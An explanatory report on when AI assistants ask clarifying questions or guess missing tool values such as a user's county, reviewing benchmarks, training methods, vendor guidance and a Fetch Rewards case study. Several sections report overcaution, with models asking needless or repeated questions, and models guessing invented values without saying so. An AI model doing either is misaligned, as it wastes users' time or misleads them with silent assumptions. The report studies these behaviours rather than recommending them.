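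Training rewards may also explain why models guess. Developers often train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. If a question ends the attempt without a reward, while a guess sometimes earns one, the model learns to guess. Liu and colleagues see signs of this in two generations of DeepSeek models. Between V3.2 (2025) and V4 Pro (2026), the ability to tell the two kinds of task apart hardly changed (d′ went from 1.27 to 1.32), but the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was readier to act on the same evidence. They would expect this change from training that rewards action, but could only infer the cause from the models' behavior because they had no control over how DeepSeek trained them. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks and reward questions in only one copy.

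The tool's schema may also push models toward guessing, because a required parameter must have a value and the format has no place for a question. None of these benchmarks compares a tool that requires a location with an otherwise identical one that accepts a blank. The closest test is the extra tool that Treviño and colleagues added, which let models ask the user a question through a valid tool call. With the same models and incomplete requests, the share of requests that GPT-4o solved rose by 25 percentage points. At least some of its earlier failures seem to have come from having no convenient way to ask.

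## Experiments that change when models ask

A developer whose model guesses too often can change its instructions, add a calculation to determine when it should ask, or retrain the model. Changing the instructions is the easiest, since it takes only a few sentences in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before every conversation.

### Telling a model to ask

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured how such an instruction affects a whole conversation. Its requests come from three public collections: general-knowledge questions (AmbigQA), requests that need a database query (Ambrosia) and requests for charts (nvBench 2.0). None of these is a collection of place lookups. Every request is ambiguous, and for each one the team listed the details needed to identify what a particular user means. "How many goals did Ronaldo score?"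 needs only one, whether the user means the Portuguese player or the Brazilian. The team ran each request once for every recorded meaning, so a model that always picks the more famous player gets it wrong when the user means the other one.

A language model plays the user but may reveal only the details on the list. If the tested model asks about a listed detail, the user supplies it. If the tested model asks about anything else, the user says "Please proceed with your best judgment." If it answers based on a wrong assumption, the user corrects the assumption. The conversation ends when the answer fits the list or after ten replies from the tested model.

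A *wrong assumption* is a detail the user had to supply as a correction because the model hadn't asked for it. A *repeated question* asks about something the model has already asked about or the user has already settled. An *irrelevant question* asks about a detail that isn't on the list. It counts for less early in the conversation, when the model knows little. For example, if a request has two possible meanings, an irrelevant question scores 0.5 before the user has revealed anything and 1 once the meaning is settled. A conversation with none of these faults is *clean*.

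The table shows averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on the general-knowledge questions.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.84% |
| Always clarify, assume nothing | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.61% |
| Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.49% |

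Telling the model to always clarify removed about two thirds of its wrong assumptions, but conversations became more than twice as long and fewer of them were clean. Each wrong assumption avoided took 4.3 extra turns. In many of the repeated questions, the model split a settled point into finer ones or asked the user to confirm something it had already understood. For a query that names a county, this would be like asking "Which state?", hearing "New York", and then asking whether the user means the whole county or one town in it.

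The same instruction worked better for charts, where clean conversations rose from 19.9 to 29.6 percent and each wrong assumption avoided took only 1.1 extra turns. Dutta and colleagues point out that the table limits how a chart request can be ambiguous, while a general question can branch in many directions. A missing state is more like the chart case because the possible answers are few and there is little left to ask once the user has picked one. That makes a blunt instruction less risky for a weather tool than the general-knowledge results suggest, though the researchers did not test this.

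To write the refined prompt, the team collected 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations, half with no instruction and half with the instruction to clarify. They used an automated review to look for recurring mistakes and revise the prompt to prevent them. The refined prompt instructs the model to ask about all the gaps at once, to treat each answer as final, and not to ask when a clear conventional default exists. With this prompt, the model took 1.5 extra turns for each wrong assumption it avoided. The share of clean conversations also rose on the other two collections, from 36.0 to 44.8 percent for database queries and from 19.9 to 32.0 percent for charts. That share had a standard deviation of about 3 points in five repeat runs, so gains of 8 to 12 points are probably real.

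Another rule in the prompt tells the model not to settle on the best-known reading of an ambiguous request. The review had found the model choosing American readings over British ones and answering at the wrong level, such as naming a team when the user wanted a league. With place names, similar mistakes would be picking the largest Henderson or confusing a city with its county. But for place names, this rule conflicts with the one about conventional defaults, because the conventional default for a name like "Boston" is also its best-known reading. The prompt leaves the model to judge which rule applies.

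Both prompts in the test tell the model that the requests it will see are ambiguous. Most requests in a real product aren't, so the results don't show how many needless questions users with complete requests would face if a product used either prompt. The simulated user also notices every wrong assumption (d = 1 in the theory section's notation), so the test probably understates the benefit of asking when several places share a name.

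Dutta and colleagues also tried Zhang and Choi's method, which samples several possible meanings of a request and asks a clarifying question when their entropy is high enough. With eight samples and a threshold of 0.5, the method made almost no difference. The share of clean conversations went from 31.8 to 29.6 percent on general questions, from 36.0 to 35.8 percent on database queries and from 19.9 to 20.6 percent on charts.

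### Calculating whether to ask about a county

SAGE-Agent, a system by Suri and colleagues that is built around the tool itself, did better. It calculates its uncertainty from the list of values that each parameter can take. Suppose the tool requires a state and a county, and a user who has already mentioned living in Oregon asks, "Any flood warnings in my county?"

1. The language model drafts the tool call, with "OR" for the state and a marker for "unknown" in place of the county.
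2. The method gives a filled-in value a certainty of 1, and an unknown value a certainty of one divided by the number of possibilities. Oregon has 36 counties, so the whole call has a certainty of 1 × 1/36, or 0.028, which is too low to run it.
3. The model writes several candidate questions and labels each with the parameter it is about. An answer to "Which county are you in?" would raise the certainty to 1, so the expected value of perfect information is 1 − 0.028 = 0.972.
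4. The method subtracts 0.5 for every earlier question about the same parameter. There hasn't been one, so the score stays at 0.972. The method asks unless the best score is below a tenth of the current certainty, here 0.003, so it asks.
5. The user replies, "I'm in Portland." Portland extends into three counties, so the certainty rises to 1/3. A second question would be worth 0.667, less the penalty of 0.5. The score of 0.167 is still above the limit of 0.033, and the assistant asks, "Multnomah, Washington or Clackamas?"
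6. The user picks one, the certainty reaches 1, and the call runs.

If the user's town had spanned only two counties, the penalty would have reduced the value of the second question from 0.5 to zero. The method would then have picked one of the two counties and run the call, with a 50% chance of checking the wrong one.

The calculation can help only if the model first marks the missing county as unknown. If the model writes in a guess such as "Multnomah" instead, the formula treats the value as known, the certainty is 1, and the call runs without a question.

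The method can also make the assistant ask too much, because it doesn't penalize the first question about any parameter. For example, the weather tool has an optional temperature unit. If the model marks the unit as unknown, its certainty is 0.5 and a question about it is worth 0.5, well above the limit. The assistant would then ask "Celsius or Fahrenheit?" even if the user would have been happy with either.

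Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, a benchmark they made from tasks involving documents, cars, stocks, travel and computer files. For the document tasks, they made requests incomplete by hiding up to three values from a successful tool call and having GPT-4o rewrite the request without them. A person then picked the most natural version. For the other subjects, they used incomplete requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. ClarifyBench has 213 incomplete requests and 241 complete ones, plus some that no tool could carry out. All the systems in the table ran on GPT-4o.

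| System | Correct calls, details missing | Questions asked | Correct calls, request complete | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| The same, with the parameter lists in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

On incomplete requests, SAGE-Agent's share of correct calls was 17 percentage points higher than the basic system's. But 13 of those points came from showing the model which values each parameter accepts, which any developer can do. The calculation itself mainly helped by cutting the number of questions almost in half. Two other published methods for deciding what to ask scored 54.3 and 45.6 percent and asked an average of 2.07 and 3.42 questions, respectively.

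SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 questions per conversation when the request was complete and 1.39 when details were missing. Suri and colleagues describe the first figure as close to the ideal of zero, but it's hard to agree when it is nearly four fifths of the second. Conversations often include follow-up requests, so the rate per request is lower. Raising the penalty for repeated questions from 0 to 0.5 cut questions on complete requests by 27 percent and hardly affected accuracy, but a penalty on repeats can't prevent the first needless question.

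### Training models to ask

A model can also learn from examples. To produce them cheaply, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ASKTOACT*, started with complete requests whose correct tool calls they already knew. They had GPT-4 delete some values from each request or replace them with vaguer ones, and kept the removed values as the answer key. The same method would work for places. If "Washington County, New York" were deleted from a request for flood warnings, the model would need to ask for the place, and the deleted name would be the right answer.

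They used 3,684 such requests to build conversations in which an assistant asks for what is missing and then makes the call. Of these conversations, 1,565 include an inserted mistake, such as asking for something the user had already said, followed by its correction. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on the conversations, but excluded the mistakes from what it learned to imitate so that it would pick up only the corrections.

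The table gives results from the hardest version of their test, in which simulated users have six different personalities. The parameter score is high when a model's calls contain the right values and no wrong ones. For AskToAct, the last column covers tools absent from its training.

| Model | Missing details recovered | Parameter score | Parameter score, unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B before training | 69.1% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
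| AskToAct | 79.5% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 76.7% | 66.0% |

Training brought a weak model close to GPT-4, but most of the improvement was in making tool calls at all. The original model already recovered 69 percent of the missing details but did almost nothing useful with them. The trained model, AskToAct, lost 21 points on unfamiliar tools, while GPT-4 lost 19 and GPT-4o lost 11. Those tools were therefore harder for all three models, and habits learned from its training tools can explain only part of AskToAct's drop.

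Training with the inserted mistakes reduced the share of absent details the model missed to 26.8 percent, compared with 34.3 percent when it trained on the plain conversations. But its share of vague questions rose from 7.4 to 15.3 percent, and its share of irrelevant ones from 7.7 to 11.5 percent. Only about 8 percent of the requests in the collection were complete, and a model trained on such a mixture may come to treat every request as incomplete. For a product in which one request in six or fewer lacks a place, a developer would want many more complete examples.

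Another approach is to reward a model for useful questions. Deng and colleagues measure how much a question and its answer change the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. The reward is the average change in log-probability across the tokens (words or pieces of words) that describe the goal. If the goal takes 20 tokens and the answer raises the probability of one of them, the county, from 0.2 to 0.9 while leaving the rest unchanged, the reward is ln(0.9/0.2)/20, or about 0.075. Not asking earns zero, and a pointless question can earn less, because the irrelevant exchange makes the goal harder to predict. During training, the simulated user gives information only in reply to a specific question, since otherwise the model could collect rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?"

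They trained a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only to ask such questions on behalf of a separate agent that does the work. The training tasks all came from online retail, and the tests covered 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 percent without questions to 27.3 percent with them, with 1.2 questions per task and 0.3 extra steps. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0 percent, slightly lower than with no questions.

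One agent's success rate on the airline tasks was 14.3 percent with no questions and 17.3 percent when Deng and colleagues used the information-gain reward. It was 8.0 percent when they instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good. These differences amount to a few tasks out of 50. The same agent averaged only 18 percent when it had the user's full instructions from the start, so missing details did not cause most of its failures.

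This design has a weakness with location queries. The small model decides whether to ask after seeing the result of a tool call, and in the paper's example a failed call reveals the missing information. A call with an invented city doesn't fail, so the small model would have to notice from the user's words alone that the city wasn't mentioned. Like an entropy threshold, the reward also doesn't account for stakes.

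Two other results concern what the training signal should contain. *When2Call* is a test in which a model must choose between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly. Suri and colleagues trained models for it with a reward that gives more weight to a tool call when the call's values are certain and to a question when they aren't. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 62.9 percent, against 45.1 percent with an ordinary reward for choosing correctly (each figure is the best of three training runs). *CLAIM* (2026) combines the entropy of a request with a language model's judgment of whether the request is ambiguous, and reports that models trained on only one of these signals made worse decisions about when to ask.

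### Reporting two kinds of uncertainty

Matsnev's method needs no training. It has the model report doubts about the request separately from doubts about its next action. Before each action, the model rates the request from 0 (complete) to 1 (critical details missing), with 0.5 meaning that the user probably has a preference they didn't state. At 0.5 or above, the model must ask. The prompt also has the model consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, which is a good way to tell requests that many places would satisfy ("anywhere warm") from those that need a particular place ("my county").

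Matsnev compared this with a prompt that asks for a single confidence score, using five models and two sets of 100 tasks. Half the shopping tasks left out a feature such as color, and half the household tasks left out either the object or where to put it, as in "put a mug somewhere." Matsnev measured the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. Averaged over the five models, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.46 for shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 for household tasks.

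Those gains look less impressive next to a model that always asks. When half the tasks are incomplete, always asking gives an F1 of 0.67, about the same as the models' average on household tasks and well above their average on shopping tasks. The models made the right choice on 68 percent of household tasks and 49 percent of shopping tasks, compared with 50 percent for always asking.

Results for individual models varied widely. GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.64 on household tasks, and 94 percent of its questions there were needed. On shopping tasks, its F1 was 0.15, and it asked about only one in ten incomplete requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved greatly on shopping tasks but got slightly worse on household tasks, where its success rate at the task itself fell from 54 to 23 percent.

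The best threshold also differed between models. On household tasks, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.74 to 0.07 but raised DeepSeek's from 0.71 to 0.88. A developer who used DeepSeek's better threshold for GPT-5.1 could end up with a model that almost never asks. The extra instructions may also take attention away from the task. Across the study's five benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6 percent with a single confidence score to 27.0 percent with the two separate scores, and Matsnev found cases in which the model spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

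### When the question comes late

In a one-step request, the assistant can ask before or after the lookup, but in a longer task it might work for twenty steps before the missing detail matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a May 2026 study by a team at the consulting firm PwC, measured how much a delay hurts the results. The team removed a detail from each of 84 tasks and supplied it partway through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the steps the model needed with full instructions. The models couldn't ask for the detail, so the experiment tested the timing of an answer separately from the model's skill at noticing a gap.

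The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing *goal* means it's unclear what the user wants, and a missing *input* means the user hasn't said which data to use.

| Tasks and missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
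| Short tool tasks, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the short tool tasks, telling the model the goal late barely helped. One task required data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and by the halfway point two of three models had chosen the wrong format and had to discard work. A missing input did less damage at first, because a model can sometimes find the right data by searching.

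According to the study's abstract, a goal loses nearly all its value after 10 percent of the task, and supplying any kind of detail after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. These claims are stronger than the results in this table. In code repair, a goal supplied 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. In the tool tasks, success with a late input fell below the baseline, from 33 to 25 percent, but that is a difference of about two cases out of 28. A third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, was so hard that timing made little visible difference. The safe conclusion is that supplying details earlier is usually better, though how much better depends on the task.

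This study has no category for a missing place, and its "location" subcategory refers to where a file is stored. The reasoning behind the categories still suggests that a missing place could resemble a missing goal or a missing input, depending on the task. If the user wants help with a benefit application, the county may determine which form to use and where to send it, so everything after the first step depends on it, as with a goal. If the user wants a ten-page report with one paragraph on local unemployment, the county affects only that paragraph, more like an input. An assistant should ask at the start in the first case and could wait in the second, though waiting gains little unless the place might turn up in a document along the way.

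Delay also wastes work. In the simulated company, the share of earlier steps that a fully informed model wouldn't have taken rose from 0 percent when the detail came 10 percent of the way through the task to 22 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through. Some of those steps were useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on the wasted work. Corrections take more effort as the task goes on (r in the theory section grows), so an assumption that is easy to correct in a weather reply may be hard to correct in a finished report.

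The team then let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 300 sessions. The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to use a tool for asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Users who always answer

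Programs played the users in all these experiments, and most were cooperative. Suri and colleagues gave theirs the correct values and told it to answer the question directly. In Matsnev's test, the model selects an action called "request clarification" instead of writing a question, and the full request appears if something was missing. None of these simulated users closes the app or has to look up which county they live in, so c remains unknown.

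Some tests include more difficult users. When Zhang and colleagues added the six personalities and some similar-looking tools, the share of questions that recovered a missing detail fell from 64 to 58 percent for GPT-4 and from 71 to 68 percent for AskToAct. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) also has six types of simulated user, some of whom give unclear or unhelpful replies. Across its 6,120 conversations, the ten models tested tended to ask too little.

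The choice of program to simulate the user can change the scores more than the choice of method does. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with an ordinary simulated user that could phrase its own replies. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63 percent when GPT-5 played the user and 45 percent when a smaller model, Phi-4, did. With the restricted user that reveals only listed details, accuracy was 62 percent in both cases. A restricted user makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it is even less like a person than an ordinary simulated user is.

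Whether an improvement carries over to another tool depends on the method. The small model that Deng and colleagues trained on retail tasks improved results by 5.4 points on airline tasks, compared with 1.4 points on retail tasks. But AskToAct did worse on unfamiliar tools, and GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions on shopping tasks. A developer with a tool that takes a state or county would have to repeat the experiment on that tool and include many complete requests. Among the studies here, only those by Suri and colleagues and by Matsnev report separately on a large share of complete requests, and in both, models asked users for details they had already given.

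## What companies tell their assistants to do, and what one product measured

Developers who don't have time for such experiments can start with the advice that model makers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a weather request to explain what happens when a value is missing, and both have also written general rules for when their models should ask.

### Anthropic's weather example, in 2024 and now

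In the example from the first section, a Claude model might fill in New York when a user asks "What's the weather?" Anthropic adds in its latest documentation that its Opus models are much more likely to notice the missing value and ask for it, while its Sonnet models might ask or infer one.

Anthropic's *Tool use examples*, written for the Claude 3 models in 2024, has nearly the same wording as this passage, but refers to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic has since removed the version numbers, so a remark about two models from 2024 now seems to cover every Opus and Sonnet. The New York call has the same identification number in both versions, and that number is a placeholder that also appears on a San Francisco call in the 2024 version. The call is therefore an illustration, not a record of what a recent model did. Anthropic gives no rates in either version.

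The 2024 version suggests one reason for the difference between the models. When a developer supplies tools, Anthropic adds its own instructions to the prompt. In 2024, it instructed Claude 3 Opus to think before answering, but instructed Sonnet and the smaller Haiku to use tools as much as possible. Anthropic noted that Sonnet and Haiku were more likely to infer missing values. Some of Opus's readiness to ask may therefore have come from its instructions rather than better judgment. Under the default setting, the added instructions are now 286 tokens long for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so the three models may well receive the same text.

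Anthropic also offered developers a prompt to make Sonnet and Haiku more careful. It tells the model to decide, for each required parameter, whether the user gave the value or the context supports a specific one. If a required value is missing, the model must ask for it and must not call the tool, even with a filler value. It must not ask about optional values. Under these rules, a model asked "What's the weather?" would ask for the location, but it could fill in New York as the state for "Washington County" if the user had just mentioned living near Albany.

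Other advice could lead the model to guess. Anthropic suggests the line "Always call a tool first before responding" to developers who want Claude to use tools more. In a weather assistant whose only tool needs a city, a model that followed this instruction would have to guess the city before it could ask the user for it.

### OpenAI's weather example

In a notebook for developers, OpenAI includes this instruction in the system prompt: "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions." OpenAI also tells the model to ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous. When the user asks "What's the weather like today", GPT-5 asks for the city and state or country.

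The model also asks whether the user prefers Celsius or Fahrenheit, although the tool's description says to infer the unit from the location. When the user replies only that they are in Glasgow, Scotland, the model fills in Celsius. The question about the unit was therefore unnecessary, and the blunt instruction probably caused it. Anthropic's longer prompt allows reasonable inferences, so it might have prevented the question.

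The same instruction doesn't always stop the model from making assumptions. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user asks about San Francisco and Glasgow, and GPT-4o fills in "Glasgow, UK" without asking, although Kentucky and Montana each have a Glasgow. Most users would want the model to make that assumption. In a third example, OpenAI forces GPT-5 to call a forecast tool for Toronto when the user hasn't said how many days to cover, and the model fills in five. These are single outputs, so they don't show how often a model would do the same.

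In a 2025 guide to its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI suggests telling the model to check each value against the required format and to ask if it is unsure. The format check helps with malformed values, but an invented "New York, NY" would pass it. The guide also includes a sample instruction to use tools proactively and to try something else when a call fails. If a developer copied both instructions, it would be unclear whether the model should ask or try something else when a call fails because the location is missing.

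### Rochester and the Giants

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI marks the reply "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation.

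Much as in the theory section, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the missing detail in the context or a trusted source before asking the user. OpenAI adds that stating an assumption the user can correct may work better than asking a trivial question. Rochester, New York, has about 211,000 people and Rochester, Minnesota, about 121,000. If requests follow population, and these are the only two candidates, New York is the right guess 64 percent of the time. With the theory section's figures for noticing and correcting errors, stating the assumption is then better than asking unless answering for the wrong Rochester is more than about 14 times as bad as asking. Listing the wrong city's colleges is surely below that limit, but giving the wrong city's flood warning could be above it.

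OpenAI treats another ambiguous name differently. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant may ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Tokyo. It may also answer for San Francisco if its memory shows that the user is a fan of that team, but OpenAI counts the same answer without that context as a violation.

OpenAI doesn't explain why a guess is right for Rochester and wrong for the Giants. Perhaps none of the three teams is likely enough to be the one the user means. It may also matter that the rejected answer, unlike the Rochester one, names the San Francisco team without inviting a correction. "Washington County", which could mean any of about thirty places, seems closer to the Giants example.

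*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values and behavior, gives less specific advice. It tells Claude to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity, but it also lists needless clarifying questions in simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, so Claude has to decide for itself whether "Rochester" is genuinely ambiguous. It also lists delivering a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why as a fault. An assistant would do this if it gave a state's unemployment rate to someone who asked for their county's and didn't point out the change.

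OpenAI's more recent advice might produce a different answer about Rochester. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* quotes sample text from the company that instructs the model to proceed when a request is clear enough to attempt. The model should ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk, and the question should be narrow. The two Rochesters have different colleges, so the state materially changes the answer, and a model could reasonably ask the question that OpenAI called a violation in 2025. It could also decide that the request is clear enough to attempt. A developer who cares which happens should probably include an example with a place name in the prompt.

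OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also advises developers not to carry over every instruction from prompts for older models, which needed more help. If a team added "Don't make assumptions" because an older model guessed too freely, that line could make a newer model ask too many questions.

All of this describes how the companies want their assistants to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI called the Model Spec partly a target and said it was not claiming that its models already follow it perfectly. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude may fall short of their ideals. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since the Rochester example, in December 2025 and August 2026, but its summaries of those revisions in *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the advice on asking questions.

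### Why autonomous work gets different advice

A person chatting with an assistant can answer a question or correct a mistake right away, so a list of colleges in the wrong Rochester wastes only a minute. When an assistant works alone for an hour, a question may halt the job until the user comes back, but a wrong assumption can spoil every later step or lead to an action that nobody can reverse. Companies therefore want agents to ask less about small details and to be more careful before they do anything consequential.

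To make the model ask fewer questions, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends a higher reasoning setting and an instruction to keep going until the query is completely resolved. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Model guidance* had a more detailed version, in which the model finishes the work that the context already authorizes before it asks anything, and seeks approval only once it has a concrete result to show. For a benefit application, the assistant might fill in the form and then ask the user to check the county before submitting it. This works well if the county is one box on the form, but if the county determines which form to use, the assistant should ask at the start, as the previous section explained.

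The OpenAI document from 2025 shows how to combine several questions into one. A user asks the assistant to plan and book a trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks once for approval. OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. An assistant could include an assumed county in such a list, so that the user would see it before it affected anything.

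Sometimes nobody is there to answer a clarifying question. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript, with only code in return. OpenAI counts asking where the code will run as a violation, presumably because another program may be waiting for the output. The approved answer states its assumption in a code comment. An assistant that supplies county statistics to a spreadsheet could similarly put the county's full name and state next to each figure.

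OpenAI also gives these rules different levels of authority. Its advice on clarifying questions is a "guideline", the lowest level, which developers and users can override. Its rules about staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects are at the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation. A developer can therefore tell the assistant never to ask which Rochester a user means, but can't cancel its duty to limit irreversible side effects.

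### Fetch forbids the question

One company that told its assistant not to ask about places also measured the result. *Location-Based Tool Selection Fix* (Chaudhary, 2025) describes the change at Fetch Rewards, whose shopping app gives people points for buying certain products. Its assistant had one tool for finding offers near a pair of coordinates and another for searching nationwide. When a user hadn't shared a location, both coordinates were zero. Fetch wanted the assistant to switch silently to the nationwide search, but the assistant usually asked for a ZIP code or city.

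Chaudhary tested the assistant on 32 requests, such as "find me coffee offers near me" and "stores around me with deals", all from one test account with no location. The assistant ran on GPT-5 mini at a low reasoning setting, with all its usual tools. Each request ran once with the old prompt and once with a new one. The new prompt told the assistant to use coordinates silently if it had them, to search nationwide if it didn't, and never to ask for a location, ZIP code or coordinates. The table shows the results of a manual review of the replies.

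| What the assistant did | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a location before trying to help | 29 | 0 |
| Searched nationwide offers | 2 | 25 |
| Asked what kind of item or offer the user wanted | 0 | 6 |
| Gave information without searching | 1 | 1 |

With the old prompt, a small model asked for the missing place in 91 percent of these requests and never ran the nearby search with invented coordinates. This result is useful on its own because the benchmarks in earlier sections have no separate score for places. The rate may not apply to "What's the weather?", because "near me" draws attention to the missing place and a city is easier to make up than a user's coordinates.

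The drop from 29 to 0 is far too large to be luck, but with one run per request, it doesn't show that the assistant will never ask. Even if it still asked 9 percent of the time, a set of 32 replies would contain no such question about one time in twenty.

Chaudhary reports that acceptable behavior rose from 9.4 to 100 percent. The 100 percent depends on how Fetch defined success. A reply failed only if it asked for a location before trying to help, which is what Fetch's own policy forbids. Six of the successful replies asked something else, such as whether the user wanted grocery or retail offers, and those users also had to answer before they saw any offers. Other definitions give lower scores:

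| Definition of success | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Did not ask for a location first | 3 of 32 (9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Searched for offers right away | 2 of 32 (6%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Searched for offers near the user | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

By the strictest of these, the new prompt changed nothing, because a list of nationwide offers doesn't show what is nearby. How much this matters depends on the request. For coffee, the assistant listed offers on Starbucks, Dunkin' and Peet's products and said they were available nationwide. Many supermarkets sell these products, so the user may have been quite happy. Someone who asks for "stores around me with deals" wants to know where to go, which a nationwide list of products doesn't show.

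The coffee reply did say that the offers were nationwide, so the assistant broadened its answer rather than silently guessing a location. But it didn't mention that the assistant lacked the user's location or that the user could share it. The reply under the old prompt had explained this and offered a choice of ZIP code, city or device location. Some users would gladly have entered a ZIP code to get local results, but under the new prompt they may never learn that they could.

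The test can't show which reply people prefer, because no real users took part. Chaudhary considers the test account representative of everyone without a location. The test also left out people who share their location or type a ZIP code in the request. A rule against asking shouldn't affect them, but only a test could confirm that.

The manual review also revealed errors in an automatic keyword check. Under the new prompt, the check flagged one reply as asking for a location, but Chaudhary attributes the flag to the wording of an error message and concludes that keyword checks overstate failures. Under the old prompt, however, the check missed at least four replies that asked for a location, since it counted 25 and the reviewer counted 29.

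Chaudhary suggests two improvements. If the account has a ZIP code but no coordinates, the assistant could search by ZIP code before falling back on nationwide offers, though another team at Fetch got mixed results when it tested this earlier. The assistant could also show some offers while the app asks for permission to use the phone's location. This would give the user something useful right away, and OpenAI also recommends asking and starting work at the same time. Fetch would need to change the draft message, which begins "We found these offers based on your area," because that would be false after a nationwide search.

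### Taking the place from context

With access to users' locations, the Fetch assistant would have had no reason to ask. A product can get a user's location from several sources, which fail in different ways.

| Source | What it records | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location field in a search tool | Whatever the developer enters for the user | The entry is out of date, or the developer entered one city for everyone |
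| Device location | Where the phone or computer is | The user is traveling but is asking about home |
| Internet address | Where the connection seems to come from | The user is on a company network or a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another city |
| Account or memory | A place the user gave earlier | The user has moved, or mentioned the place for some other reason |

Anthropic's 2024 documentation included an example of the internet-address method. A user asks about the weather "where I am", and Claude first calls a tool named `get_location`, which returns San Francisco. Claude then passes that city to the weather tool and names it in the reply as the user's current location, so the user could spot a mistake. Anthropic warns that if a developer has the model make dependent calls all at once, the model will probably guess the values it doesn't have yet, which here would be the city.

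The `get_location` tool takes no input from the model, so the application has to supply the user's IP address. If a programmer looks up the address of the application's own server instead, every user will seem to live near the same data center.

A developer also has to decide how to record a missing location. Fetch used zero for both coordinates, but latitude 0, longitude 0 is a real point in the Atlantic off West Africa. A weather tool could accept it and return a forecast for the open sea. An explicit blank is safer because the tool can reject it.

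When people travel, the right source for their location depends on the request. If someone from Ohio is in Chicago for the week, the phone's location is best for "Do I need an umbrella?" and their home address is best for "When is my property tax due?" An assistant that has both can choose based on the question. If it has only one, it can still name the place in its reply. When two sources give different places and the wording doesn't show which one applies, the assistant should be less confident in its guess and more willing to ask.

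None of these sources helps much when the user asks on behalf of someone else, like the user in Albany whose mother lives in Pennsylvania. The best clue is the wording. Phrases like "near me" refer to the device's location, while "my mother" or "when we get there" suggest that the assistant should look for a place earlier in the conversation and ask if it doesn't find one.

### Privacy

Chaudhary says Fetch's rule against asking also follows its privacy policy. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since a ZIP code the user types becomes part of the conversation, which the company may store or pass to other tools. And if a user has refused to let the app use their location, asking for their ZIP code is arguably a way around that refusal.

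But the same prompt has the assistant silently use the phone's coordinates when it has them. Coordinates can identify a single house, while a typical ZIP code covers thousands of people. A person who is asked for their location also knows what they are revealing and can reveal less, such as only their state. So a ban on questions protects people from pressure to disclose their location, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how much the company learns about them. A product that never asks but collects precise locations in the background could be worse for privacy than one that asks for a county when it needs one.

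Fetch also tells the assistant not to display coordinates or raw addresses, and to prefer words like "nearby" or the names of stores. This makes sense if other people might see the screen. But "nearby" doesn't show which place the assistant used, so a user whose phone reports an old location may not notice that the results are for the wrong town. Naming the town would reveal little and let the user catch the mistake.

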